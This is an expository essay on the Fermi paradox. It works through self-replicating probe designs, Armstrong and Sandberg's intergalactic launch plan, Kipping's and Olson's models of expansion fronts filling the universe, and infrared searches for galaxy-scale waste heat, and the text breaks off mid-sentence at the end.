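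Settlers may also have been here so long ago that we can't tell. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues think that if a settlement had existed on Earth for 10,000 years, four billion years ago, it would almost certainly have left no trace in the rocks. Or the Solar System may not be suitable for settlement, perhaps because settlers couldn't live with Earth's biology or chose not to disturb it. In that case, nearby stars could be full of settlements.

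### What if the settlers are machines?

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) distinguishes a species that gradually settles inviting worlds from the "indifferent, machine-like expansion" of probes. He says the Aurora effect is "plausibly muted" for machines, but doesn't calculate by how much. The models for living settlers allow a rough estimate of the reduction.

Slow population growth would hardly delay machines. Freitas's seed factory grows by 1.3 percent a year, 13 times the rate of Jones's colonists. It also launches probes because it is programmed to, not because it is crowded.

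Machines would also take less energy to send. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 0.05c would weigh ten million tonnes and require about six years' energy output from a civilization of 900 billion people occupying an entire planetary system. Freitas's probe only has to deliver its 443-ton seed.

Scarcity could still slow machines down, depending on what they need. A machine that needed only rock and starlight would find both at most stars. Freitas's probe also needs a giant planet for fuel and a moon with enough of the right metals. If only one star in ten had these, probes with a range of ten light-years would often have to wait for another suitable star to drift closer, but a range of 16 light-years would let them spread freely. With Barlow's range of 100 light-years, one suitable star in 2,600 would be enough. The probes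 could still visit the other stars but might leave them unused.

Machines would leave fewer gaps than colonists because their decisions would vary less. Two-thirds of independent cultures might well lose interest in colonizing, but that should not happen with identical probes. For a probe, Landis's P is the chance that it arrives in working order and launches copies. If P were 99 percent and each star had only five others within reach, about ten stars out of 100 billion would have no neighbor that launched probes. This estimate assumes that failures are independent and that the probes keep their original goals. Probes that developed their own values could leave gaps just as Landis's colonies do.

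Machines would also wear out, but they could launch copies long before then. If a factory launches its first probe after 1,000 years and keeps working for 10,000, about 90 percent of suitable stars would have a working factory, according to the steady-state formula. Wreckage from dead factories on an airless moon could last far longer than ruins on Earth, so a past visit by machines would be easier to detect than one by settlers who lived and died here.

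An expansion of machines would stop if each probe left, on average, fewer than one working successor. At 0.9 successors per probe, a single launch would produce an average of ten probes, including the original, before the line died out. A shortage of an essential material, damage in flight or a design error could keep the average below one. A design error would stop only that design, and its builders could launch a better one. Only a problem that no builder could engineer around would stop every expansion.

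## Could the spread cross from galaxy to galaxy?

An expansion that had filled the Milky Way would face a much wider gap. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away, half a million times as far as a five-light-year hop, with almost nothing to mine on the way. At 0.0003c, the speed of Tipler's probe, the trip would take more than eight billion years. A ship between galaxies therefore has to be fast, and even then it has to lie dormant for millions of years.

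In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argued that such ships would take few resources for any civilization able to settle other stars. Their plan uses machines that nobody has built but that known physics seems to allow. It sends probes straight to every galaxy within reach instead of spreading from one galaxy to the next. Each probe that arrives builds a launch site and sends probes to all the stars around it, so two or three generations of copies would reach nearly every star. So few generations would leave far less room for copying errors, or for selection of the fastest variants, than 20,000 would.

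### A payload of 30 grams

Stopping each gram at the destination takes a great deal of fuel, so the plan depends on a light payload. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a replicator would weigh at most 500 tons, about the weight of Freitas's seed, and used 30 grams as their working figure. They pointed out that the smallest acorns weigh about a gram, and that an acorn is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a huge factory for making more acorns. Their replicator would land on an asteroid, spread small solar collectors, crawl like a centipede and draw minerals from the rock as roots do.

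Memory would make up almost none of a probe's weight. If stored as densely as information in DNA, the nine trillion bits of instructions in Freitas's probe would weigh about a hundred-millionth of a gram.

The payload is still the most speculative part of the plan, because nobody has a design for a 30-gram object that could start an industry on bare rock. An acorn grows in soil, with air and water around it, and doesn't have to refine metal or make computer chips.

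### A rocket that only brakes

The probe carries a rocket to stop itself at the other end. The relativistic rocket equation gives the speed v that it can lose:

v/c = tanh(s × ln(M/m))

Here M is the mass before braking, m is the mass that remains afterward, and s is the effective speed of the exhaust as a fraction of the speed of light. The function tanh never exceeds one, so no amount of fuel gives a speed above that of light. Solving for M gives

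M = m × e^(artanh(v/c) / s)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. The exhaust speed depends on η, the fraction of the fuel's mass that the engine turns into energy:

s = √(2η − η²)

For a fission rocket, s is about 0.04. Stopping from 0.5c then takes a starting mass about a million times the payload, so 30 grams becomes 31 tons, which Armstrong and Sandberg rounded up to 35. They paired each type of engine with a speed that it could manage:

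| Engine | Exhaust speed | Launch speed | Probe mass | Probes per galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimatter | 0.57c | 0.99c | 5 kilograms | 40 |
| Fusion | 0.084c | 0.8c | 15 tons | 2 |
| Fission | 0.04c | 0.5c | 35 tons | 2 |

If the rocket also had to launch the probe, it would need the same million-to-one ratio twice over, and the fission probe would weigh about 32 million tons. A launcher that stays behind would therefore accelerate the probe. It could be a coilgun, which pulls the probe along a barrel with magnets, or a laser or particle beam that pushes it. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that half the launcher's energy would go into the probe's motion, but they didn't design the launcher in detail. Even accelerating at 10,000 times Earth's gravity, a probe would need a coilgun barrel about 140 million kilometers long to reach 0.5c, nearly the distance from Earth to the Sun.

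### Spares for the dust

At 0.99c, a grain weighing 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a probe could survive a blow that hard, repair itself and carry on, but that any heavier grain would destroy it. If there are ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, a probe with a cross-section A that travels a distance d survives with probability e^(−dAρ). The number to launch for an average of one survivor is

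R = e^(dAρ)

For the most distant galaxies within reach at 0.99c, R is about 31. The paper proposes launching 40 probes to "guarantee that one arrives," but that would still leave about a 27 percent chance that none did. A 99 percent chance of at least one arriving would take about 140 probes.

Slower probes can survive hits from heavier grains, which are rarer, so two probes per galaxy would be enough. But this assumes that a probe can fold into a cross-section of one square centimeter while it coasts. At that cross-section, 35 tons of uranium would form a rod about 18 kilometers long. A shorter, wider probe would hit more grains, though it could presumably also survive harder impacts.

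Armstrong and Sandberg warned that ten times as much coarse dust would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies nearest to ours. But by their formula, 40 probes would then have the same odds over a tenth of the distance, which is still about 1.3 billion light-years.

Dust is much thicker inside a galaxy, so they conceded that launching directly from the Sun might not work. The expansion might first have to cross thousands of light-years of its own galaxy to set up launch sites outside the dusty disc.

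### Six hours of sunlight

The energy comes from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, made from Mercury. Robots start with one square kilometer of solar panels on the surface. They mine rock, throw it into orbit and turn it into mirrors, which beam power back to the mine. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed five years to turn each batch of rock into working mirrors, and assumed that half the planet would be usable. Because more mirrors mean faster mining, the whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four. Even if each batch took 50 years, the work would still be finished within about three centuries.

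The six hours in the title are for the fusion probes, which need the most energy. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes about 1.5 billion probes, and each needs 9 × 10^20 joules to reach 0.8c, or about 1.4 × 10^30 joules altogether. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 joules a second. The mirrors deliver a third of that, and the launcher passes on half of what it receives, so the probes get about 6.3 × 10^25 joules a second. Dividing the total by this rate gives 21,600 seconds, or six hours. The antimatter fleet would take a little over two hours and the fission fleet half an hour.

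These times measure the energy needed, not how quickly the probes would be launched. Launching the fusion probes in that time would mean firing 70,000 a second. A civilization could instead spread the launches over centuries, using very little of its energy supply at any given time.

With a 500-ton replicator, the fusion fleet would need 11,400 years of sunlight and the fission fleet 938 years. Armstrong and Sandberg considered those times trivial on a cosmic scale, but the fission fleet would also need more than 10^20 kilograms of uranium, about 40,000 times their estimate of what Mercury contains. Mercury's uranium would be enough for a few thousand galaxies at most.

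### Where the plan is weakest

Several assumptions are cautious. The probes have no shields, and they don't brake against the magnetic field of the galaxy they enter, although a magnetic sail might let them do so with little fuel.

Armstrong and Sandberg described the fission engine as possibly the least conservative part of the design, because they assumed that it would extract 90 percent of the energy theoretically available from its uranium. They noted that current reactor designs could exceed 50 percent. The efficiency appears in the exponent of the rocket equation, so even a small loss sharply increases the probe's mass. The plan could still work at 50 percent, though each probe would weigh about 3,500 tons instead of 35, and launching the fleet would take two days of sunlight instead of half an hour. At 10 percent, each probe would weigh some 30 trillion tons and the fleet would outweigh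 the Earth, so the plan would fail unless the probes flew more slowly.

The antimatter probes depend on a technology that is further from being available. Their energy budget implies factories that turn at least half the energy they receive into antimatter, and today's particle accelerators are far less efficient.

The paper covers dormancy much more briefly, arguing that a payload able to stay inert between stars could probably do so between galaxies. But at 0.5c, a five-light-year trip takes ten years, while the flight to Andromeda takes five million. Engineers have no experience with machines that must start up after even a thousand years. Olson thinks the probe might need more shielding and periodic "data scrubbing", which means reading the memory and correcting errors before they accumulate. Scrubbing would require some part of the probe to keep working throughout the flight.

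Some fuels would also decay on the way. The fusion reaction in the plan uses tritium, half of which decays every 12 years, so almost none would be left on arrival. Tritium decays into helium-3, which also fuses with deuterium and releases slightly more energy, but only at higher temperatures. A fission probe running on uranium-235, which has a half-life of about 700 million years, would lose only half a percent of its fuel on the way to Andromeda, but half of it on a flight of 350 million light-years. Antimatter doesn't decay, but its container would have to keep it from touching ordinary matter for the entire journey.

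None of these problems obviously rules out a flight to Andromeda. But most of the galaxies in the plan would take billions of years to reach, and flights that long are much more doubtful.

### How far anything can get

The space between galaxies is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. This reduces how far a coasting probe can travel in two ways. The gap ahead of it widens while it flies, and it slows down relative to the galaxies around it because each region it enters is already moving away from the probe's starting point. The slowing also reduces the fuel the probe needs for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg considered one-kilogram probes with only enough fuel for steering, which would coast until they had almost stopped at a distant galaxy.

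Even light sent now will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. Olson puts this limit at about 16 billion light-years, measured to where each galaxy is now rather than where it will be when the probe arrives. The region within the limit is the reachable universe, which Ord (2021) calls the affectable universe in *The Edges of Our Universe*. It makes up about 4 percent of the volume of the observable universe, whose edge is some 46 billion light-years away. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in long-exposure images such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed the limit, and we see them by light they emitted long ago. Even so, *A Map of the Universe* estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10^21 stars.

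Slower probes reach less. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated how many bright galaxies a direct flight from here could reach, and also ran the calculation backward to find how many could have sent a probe that would be here by now:

| Launch speed | Farthest reach (light-years) | Galaxies reachable from here | Could have reached us if launched 2 billion years ago | If launched 5 billion years ago |
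|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 4 billion | 116 million | 2.6 million | 77 million |
| 0.8c | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 9.6 million | 245 million |
| 0.99c | 13.3 billion | 4.1 billion | 17 million | 388 million |

This makes the absence of visitors harder to explain, since a builder in any of millions of galaxies could have sent them. In *Silence in the sky* (2013), an Oxford University summary, Sandberg said that the result makes Fermi's question tougher "by a factor of billions," but the paper's own highest count is 388 million galaxies.

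The figures for outward reach are too low if probes can stop to refuel. In *Space races*, Sandberg reports Armstrong's calculation that a probe launched at 0.5c would get 86 percent farther if it stopped every billion years and then returned to its original speed. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, this would put about 750 million galaxies within reach instead of 116 million.

Olson says that if the probes are fast, colonies in seven out of eight of the galaxies they reach will never be able to send a message back to the Milky Way. Suppose the probes travel at almost the speed of light, so that the limit for both probes and messages is 16 billion light-years at present distances. The outward trip and the reply must together fit within that limit, so a reply can arrive only from galaxies within eight billion light-years. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume,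 so only one in eight of the reachable galaxies is close enough.

Barlow's rule that colonies should keep asking Earth whether to continue could not work in the other seven. The builders would have to put whatever they wanted there into the probe before launch.

Distance could also protect fugitives. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a group fleeing its rulers could head for galaxies near the limit of reach, travelling so fast that by the time anyone worked out which way it had gone, no pursuer could catch it.

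Delaying launch puts little of the universe out of reach. The distance limit shrinks by about one light-year a year, which removes roughly one part in five billion of the reachable universe, or about one galaxy by the paper's count of bright galaxies. An intelligence with no rivals could wait a million years and lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies it could have reached.

### When a later launch wins

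Rivals would make waiting more dangerous, although the first to launch doesn't necessarily win. Olson imagines one group sending probes at 50 percent of the speed of light and a competitor sending them at 51 percent. The slower probes take 5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the faster ones take about 4.9 million. If both groups launch together, the competitor arrives almost 100,000 years ahead, which may be long enough to take the whole galaxy. It could still win if it launched a thousand years later.

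If the second group launches D years later, it catches up after a distance of

L = D / (1/v₁ − 1/v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two speeds as fractions of the speed of light, and L is in light-years. For 50 and 51 percent, that is about 25 light-years for each year of delay. A rival ten years behind would overtake at 255 light-years, and one a thousand years behind at about 25,000. The earlier group would keep the stars near home, and the later one would get the other galaxies.

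That assumes the earlier group does nothing more after launching. Its colonies could refuel and launch again, with more energy to use and plans for better engines sent by radio from home. In *Space races*, Sandberg describes a race to a target 200 light-years away. One group sends its probes directly at 0.83c and arrives in 240 years. The other has fewer resources and could reach only 0.55c, which would take 361 years. But if it first takes over nearby star systems and uses their energy for a faster launch, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it would have to gather energy for at least seven years but no more than 40, because a longer delay would give its rival too much of a head start.

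A head start matters more once everyone can travel as fast as physics allows. Interstellar gas sets one practical limit on speed, because it hits a fast probe like a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that at 0.87c the gas delivers 46 kilowatts per square meter, more than 30 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. But a head start would matter more than speed only if the competitors were very evenly matched. Even a probe traveling at 0.99c would reach Andromeda about 23,000 years after one launched at the same time at 0.999c.

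Civilizations in different galaxies may start hundreds of millions of years apart, and a 1 percent advantage in speed can't make up for that. If the slower expansion in Olson's example had a head start of a billion years, the faster one would not overtake it within the reachable universe. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2014) models such competitors on the assumption that nobody can retake occupied space. In its standard example, where every front moves at 0.5c, a very early civilization ends up with hundreds of times as much space as one that starts today, because much of the later one's neighborhood is already taken.

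Large differences in speed still matter. In the same model, the share of the universe that each type of expansion takes depends on how often it starts, multiplied by the cube of its speed. A type that is ten times slower has to start a thousand times as often to take an equal share. Kipping leaves out this competition by giving every expansion the same speed.

So the first expansionist in a region of the universe would probably take much of it, but could lose most of that to faster probes launched from its own planet soon afterward. Olson concludes that anyone who had launched probes and wanted to be certain of their success would have a reason to prevent all later launches. In his worst case, a sufficiently committed group would leave a "poison pill" for everyone still on Earth.

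## Could many galaxies already be lifeless because of it?

Builders in other galaxies may have had billions of years to launch intergalactic probes. If even a tiny fraction of galaxies produced one, the probes and their copies could have reached most of the others by now. Whether the galaxies they reached would count as lifeless depends on how the word is defined.

### Dead, empty or merely closed

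The worst case is a sterilized galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) points out that mutated probes could do this even if their builders meant no harm. Machines might also turn planets into computing material, with no more regard for the inhabitants than a property developer has for small animals on a building site.

A galaxy could also be full of working machines that have no experiences. Or it could be full of conscious minds, perhaps far more than would ever have evolved there, that use every suitable planet and leave no room for a new species. "Lifeless" is an odd word for a galaxy full of minds. A more neutral term is "transformed galaxy", meaning one that an expansion front has filled, so that new living worlds and observers no longer arise in it.

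Kipping's 2026 model of how such expansions fill the universe requires only that new observers stop arising. He says he does not mean "literal sterilization." Microbes could survive on every planet, and the builders' descendants could be thriving. If half of all galaxies are transformed in the model, those galaxies could be lifeless or heavily populated.

The model excludes expansions that transform nothing, such as a fleet that surveys every star but leaves the planets alone, or guards that stop only other probes. It also excludes machines that plant life on new worlds, because they would produce more observers. One reader of Centauri Dreams wondered whether Earth might be the result of such a spread.

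### Counting the fronts that could have arrived

Kipping calculates the chance that a random galaxy is still untouched. The spawn rate, λ, is the number of expansions that start spontaneously per galaxy per billion years. It is zero until some start time and constant afterward. Each expansion immediately sends out a front in all directions at speed u, measured relative to the galaxies it is passing, and a galaxy is transformed as soon as a front arrives.

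The galaxies have been moving apart the whole time, so he measures distances as they are today. Let a(t) be the size of the universe at time t compared with its size now. When a was 0.5, galaxies were half as far apart, and a front that advanced one light-year covered what are now two. A front that started at time t′ has therefore reached a distance of

r = ∫ u dt / a(t)

where the integral adds up its progress from t′ until today.

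An expansion that began at t′ could have reached our chosen galaxy only if it began within that distance, in a sphere of volume

V = (4π/3) × r³

If there are n galaxies per unit of volume, the sphere contains nV of them, and λnV expansions start there per billion years. The sphere is larger for earlier dates because those fronts have had longer to travel. Adding up all the dates gives the average number of fronts that should have arrived by now:

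X = λT + λn ∫ V dt′

Here T is the time since expansions first became possible, and λT covers any that started in the chosen galaxy itself. If expansions start at random and independently of one another, the chance that none has arrived is e^(−X), so the fraction of galaxies that are transformed is

f = 1 − e^(−X) = 1 − e^(−kλ)

The number k combines every factor except the spawn rate: the speed of the fronts, the start time, the spacing of the galaxies and the history of the universe's expansion. It is almost exactly proportional to the cube of the fronts' speed.

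The sum leaves out the fronts that start from newly transformed galaxies. Each one starts at the edge of the front that transformed its galaxy and moves at the same speed, so it never gets ahead of that front.

Another simplification is that a galaxy fills instantly. Kipping assumes one galaxy in every cube 15 million light-years on a side. A front moving at 0.1c takes 150 million years to travel that far, while the fast ships of the earlier example needed only 11 million years to fill a galaxy. Even if every galaxy had to be full before any probes left it, the front would slow by only about 7 percent. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, also assume a constant speed, noting that the probes regain their full speed at each galaxy, so the front doesn't gradually slow down as a coasting probe would.

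### When could the first expansion have begun?

Kipping bases his cautious start time on Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than Earth. It shows that rocky planets existed when the universe was 2.8 billion years old. If life there took as long as ours to produce a species with advanced technology, expansions could have begun 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, or 6.5 billion years ago.

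His other start time is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, or about 9.3 billion years ago. If evolution always took as long as it did on Earth, this would require a rocky planet at the moment of the Big Bang. The date therefore requires evolution to have been faster somewhere else. Kipping considers that likely, since it would be surprising if evolution were fastest on Earth.

### How few it takes

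With these start times, Kipping calculated how many galaxies would have to start an expansion, counting all of them up to now:

| Front speed | Earliest start after the Big Bang | To fill half the universe | To fill 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 7.3 billion years | 1 in 240,000 galaxies | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.1c | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Near light speed | 4.5 billion years | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 million |

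He counts about 100 billion stars per galaxy, so in the first row, expansions starting from one star in 24 quadrillion would be enough to fill half the universe. In the last row, a thousandth as many starts are enough because the fronts move ten times as fast as in the row above.

These fractions are tiny, but at Kipping's density the observable universe contains about 120 billion galaxies. Half-filling it would take many separate expansions scattered across space, several hundred thousand in the first row and about a hundred in the last. One expansionist civilization might be enough for a galaxy but not for the universe, although Centauri Dreams writes that one among 100 quintillion stars would be enough even if all the others decided against building the probes. A front that set out 6.5 billion years ago at 0.1c has reached galaxies that are now about 850 million light-years away, and the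 sphere behind it is about six millionths of the observable universe. Kipping told Universe Today that no single expansion takes over the universe at that speed.

### Checking the first result by hand

The integral is much simpler in a universe that doesn't expand. A front that started s billion years ago has traveled a distance us, so leaving out the negligible λT, the average number of arrivals is

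X = (π/3) × n × λ × u³ × T⁴

A sphere of radius uT contains every place from which a front could have arrived. On average, (4π/3) × nλu³T⁴ expansions have started within it, but only a quarter of them started early enough for their fronts to arrive, so the formula has π/3 instead of 4π/3.

Kipping's density works out at 288,000 galaxies in a cube a billion light-years on a side. In units of billions of years and billions of light-years, u is 0.1 and T is 6.5, which gives

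X = 1.047 × 288,000 × 0.001 × 1,785 × λ ≈ 540,000 × λ

Half the galaxies are transformed when e^(−X) is one half, so X is 0.69. That gives a spawn rate of about 1.3 per million galaxies per billion years, twice Kipping's result of 0.65.

The difference comes from the expansion of the universe. When the first fronts set out, galaxies were only 58 percent as far apart as they are now, so a front passed more of them per light-year traveled. The oldest fronts have reached galaxies 850 million light-years away instead of 650 million, which more than doubles the volume they have covered. Later fronts gained less, and the overall effect is about a factor of two. With the earlier start time, galaxies were only 41 percent as far apart when the first fronts set out, so the hand calculation is too high by a factor of 2.8.

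The hand calculation is compatible with Kipping's remark to Universe Today that cosmic expansion is "almost like a friction" that makes the universe harder to fill. The calculation shows that fronts have reached more galaxies than they would have if galaxies had always been as far apart as they are today. Kipping is comparing the real universe with one where galaxies stayed as close together as they once were, which would have let fronts reach even more of them.

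Olson and Ord provide another check. In their model the untouched fraction of the universe is

e^(−αv³s)

where v is the speed of the fronts, α is the highest rate at which expansions start in a given volume, and s is about 1,268 in the same units. At 0.1c and Kipping's density of galaxies, half the universe is full if the peak rate is 1.9 starts per million galaxies per billion years. That is about three times his figure, mainly because their rate varies as Earthlike planets form and age, while his is at full strength from the beginning.

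The start time matters more than either correction. If no expansion could begin until two billion years ago, perhaps because intelligence nearly always takes longer to evolve than it did here, then by the hand formula, an expansion would have to start in about one galaxy in 3,500 to fill half the universe at 0.1c.

Kipping also assumes that a transformed galaxy stays transformed. The machines might instead die out, and new life might evolve on their planets. If a new species needs 4.5 billion years to evolve, this would make little difference yet in sterilized galaxies. In the hand calculation, fronts had reached only about 0.6 percent of galaxies by 4.5 billion years ago, so nearly all galaxies sterilized since then would still have no new observers. Recovery could be much faster in galaxies where animals survived.

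### Is a half-filled universe a brief stage?

If half the universe is full, we could simply be living in the other half. Kipping objects that half-filling is the tipping point of a rapid transition, and that small changes in his assumptions would fill the rest. The formula shows how sensitive the result is to the spawn rate:

| Spawn rate, compared with the rate that half-fills the universe | Galaxies transformed by now |
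|---|---|
| One tenth | 7% |
| Half | 29% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice | 75% |
| Five times | 97% |
| Ten times | 99.9% |

Going from half full to 99.9 percent full takes ten times as many starts, or fronts that are a little more than twice as fast. These changes are small compared with our uncertainty about how often civilizations like ours arise. Before looking at any evidence, Olson and Ord consider every order of magnitude from 10^10 down to 10^−100 equally plausible for the rate at which they arise in a given volume. Going from 1 percent of galaxies transformed to 99 percent takes a factor of about 460, which is less than three of those 110 orders of magnitude. An order of magnitude picked at random from that range would probably give a universe that was almost empty or almost full.

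The transition could still take billions of years. In the hand calculation, X grows with the fourth power of time, so it increases tenfold when the elapsed time grows by a factor of 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. If the universe is half full 6.5 billion years after the first expansions, it is 99.9 percent full after 11.6 billion, and the five billion years in between are longer than the Earth has existed. In the real universe, galaxies will keep moving apart, and going from half full to 99.9 percent full would take about eight billion years if the spawn rate stays constant.

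In a universe that doesn't expand, the formula shows filling at its fastest when about 53 percent of galaxies are transformed, at roughly 21 percentage points per billion years. Filling then slows because the fronts increasingly run into space that others have already taken. The formula therefore doesn't produce the runaway process that Centauri Dreams describes beyond the halfway point, a point it compares to water turning into steam. Getting from 10 percent to 90 percent takes 4.7 billion years, long enough for a planet to form and evolve a species like ours, so we could find ourselves partway through the transition without living at an exceptional moment.

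### A model with delays and fuel

Olson's 2015 model of competing expansions is a more elaborate version of this calculation. He borrowed the mathematics from physicists who study phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new state appear at random and grow until they fill all of space. Kipping describes his own model as a stripped-down version of Olson's.

Olson bases the rate at which expansions start on the history of star formation, rather than assuming a constant rate. In his model, star formation peaks three billion years after the Big Bang and has now fallen to a tenth of that peak. Earthlike planets become more common as earlier stars produce the heavy elements needed to form them. An expansion can start only from a planet between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, so hardly any start until the universe is about 7.5 billion years old.

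He also separates the arrival of the first probes from the transformation of the matter around them. In his standard example, the probes travel at half the speed of light and take another 100 million years to transform that matter. One expansion starts every billion years in a volume equal to 100 cubes, each a billion light-years on a side. At Kipping's density, that volume holds about 29 million galaxies. In this example, the universe is about 88 percent full today.

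With the same speed and start rate, and the later of his two start times, Kipping's formula gives 99 percent. Most of the difference comes from Olson's varying start rate. The delay explains little of it, since losing 100 million years out of 6.5 billion reduces X by about 6 percent. In both models, a rate this low would nearly fill the universe, although an expansion starting today in Olson's example would end up with only about 90,000 galaxies.

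Olson assumes that expansionists also burn matter as fuel, perhaps by feeding it to microscopic black holes and collecting the radiation. In the standard example, they can use 2.5 percent of the matter in their territory and burn half of the remaining usable matter every ten billion years. That 2.5 percent is more matter than all the stars contain, so they would also have to collect gas. The radiation they produced would slow the expansion of the universe by at most about one part in 10,000. Olson calls his figures for how much they burn and how quickly "effectively pure guesses," but setting them to zero would hardly change how much of the universe is full.

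When the probes are very fast, the delay can make the edge of the transformed region advance faster than light, although the probes never do. In another of Olson's examples, they travel at 0.94c and take 800 million years to transform what they reach. Space expands during the wait, so the places where the changes appear are farther apart than they were when the probes passed. With these figures, the edge moved faster than light until the universe was about 11.5 billion years old. Anyone it reached before then would have had no warning, because light from the changes could not have arrived first.

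In this example, self-replicating intelligence has now filled 98.8 percent of the universe. Transformed galaxies are visible from only 2.5 percent of the untouched remainder, so nearly everyone still living there would see an ordinary sky.

Olson chose these values to illustrate what could happen, and says that the standard example should not be taken as the most probable one. He kept the start rates very low in every example because otherwise the universe would already be full. So the models assume, rather than predict, that expansions are rare, to allow for a galaxy that looks as empty as ours.

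Both models also treat galaxies as evenly spread, a good approximation only over distances above about 250 million light-years. Olson warns in a follow-up, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), that smaller regions might not grow as neat spheres. An expansion at 0.1c that began in the last two billion years would not yet have spread 250 million light-years.

### A limit on how often expansions start

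Kipping told Universe Today that his firmest conclusion is an upper limit on how often these expansions start. If more than one galaxy in 100,000 had ever started one, and they spread at a tenth of the speed of light, at least 99.9 percent of the universe would be full. If our experience rules that out, fewer than one star system in ten quadrillion has ever started an expansion. He considers this by far the strongest statistical statement anyone can make in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

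The argument's strength comes almost entirely from the assumption that probes can travel between galaxies. If they travel at 0.01c, one galaxy in a hundred would have to start an expansion for the universe to become 99.9 percent full. If they can't travel between galaxies, each galaxy can be filled only from within, and reaching the same level would take an average of about seven starts per galaxy. In that case, we can infer very little about other galaxies from the fact that ours is untouched.

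The limit also doesn't explain why expansions are rare. If a typical galaxy has produced 1,000 technological civilizations, fewer than one in 100 million of them can have started an intergalactic expansion at 0.1c. But if there has been only one civilization for every 100,000 galaxies, all of them might have done so. Kipping told Universe Today that he has no good answer for why the number should be so small.

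The true spawn rate could be far below the upper limit. Kipping calculates how many galaxies would be transformed for an assumed speed, start time and spawn rate, but he doesn't estimate the spawn rate from observations of other galaxies. The limit is based only on the observation that our own galaxy is untouched, and nobody like us could have evolved in a transformed galaxy to observe otherwise. A spawn rate of zero would also fit that observation, because every galaxy would then be untouched under Kipping's formula. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* concludes that its modeling is consistent with either expansionists that exist but cannot be seen or no expansionists at all.

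## What do the quiet sky and our own existence tell us?

Other galaxies offer a test that doesn't depend on our living in them. If expansionists have taken over some of them and use a lot of energy, astronomers should be able to see the heat. A civilization that collected much of its galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, making the galaxy dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. The usual picture is a swarm of solar collectors around each star, called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who in 1960 suggested looking for them.

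### Galaxies that glow with waste heat

The Ĝ survey, short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies, uses data from WISE, a satellite that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. In a rough first result in 2014, Wright and colleagues found very few galaxies, if any, that could be turning more than 40 percent of their starlight into waste heat. In 2015, Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies. None was turning more than 85 percent of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half. The 50 include Arp 220, where dust warmed by newborn stars gives off the same kind of infrared light as waste heat would.

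Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set a separate upper limit on the waste heat from each of 19,617 nearby galaxies. They treated all the light WISE had measured at its two longest wavelengths as waste heat, added a margin for error, and calculated the total energy. For machinery at about room temperature, the typical limit was 1.8 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. When a search of N galaxies finds nothing, the true share is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. Huang and colleagues concluded that at most one nearby galaxy in 6,200 turns more than 21 percent of a Milky Way's starlight into heat at that temperature.

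Huang and colleagues' method can rule out that a galaxy has been transformed, but it can't identify one that has. They removed galaxies whose colors suggested a burst of star formation or a black hole swallowing gas, and they concede that a transformed galaxy might look the same. They got almost the same result when they kept those galaxies in. But a galaxy that glowed with waste heat would have had a limit above 21 percent, so they would have counted it as untested rather than as a discovery. The figure of one in 6,200 is based on the assumption that none of the untested galaxies is transformed.

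Olivia Curtis, Wright and colleagues made a similar criticism in an August 2026 paper. They modeled the light of 129 galaxies in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the infrared. A swarm has to re-emit the starlight it absorbs as heat, so it would dim a galaxy's starlight and brighten its infrared by matching amounts. To test the method, they made 1,419 altered versions of the data with artificial swarms that absorbed up to half the starlight. They could detect swarms that absorbed 4 or 5 percent in old galaxies that had stopped forming stars, but in spirals, where warm dust interferes with the measurement, a swarm had to absorb about 20 percent.

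A model with a swarm fit none of the 129 galaxies better than a model without one. But because the sample is small, the result shows only that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies have swarms that absorb a quarter of their starlight. Galaxies with dust around a feeding black hole were the hardest to interpret. For one of these, M77, the initial estimate was that a swarm absorbed 18 percent of the starlight. When Wright and colleagues left out the galaxy's center, where the black hole heats the dust, the estimate fell to 10 percent, with an uncertainty large enough to include zero.

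The widest search covered about three million galaxies but tested only one extreme possibility. In 2016, Brian Lacki looked for galaxies completely enclosed behind screens slightly warmer than empty space and found none, as Wright and colleagues recount.

All these searches would miss an expansionist that used little power. If every star in the Milky Way had an industry the size of humanity's, those industries would together use about one part in 12 trillion of the galaxy's starlight, hundreds of billions of times too little to detect. Olson's guards, which use as little power as possible, could hold a galaxy without any visible effect.

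### Neighbors are not independent tests

Most of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues studied are between about 160 and 380 million light-years away. In the hand calculation for a universe that doesn't expand, the oldest fronts moving at 0.1c have traveled 650 million light-years. A single front that old would have overrun thousands of these galaxies together, and might well have overrun ours too. The sample therefore provides far fewer than 19,617 separate tests.

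The same calculation gives a better idea of how much the survey can rule out. Let X again be the average number of fronts that should have reached a given galaxy by now. An observer whose galaxy they have all missed should see the edges of some others nearby. The average number within a distance D is

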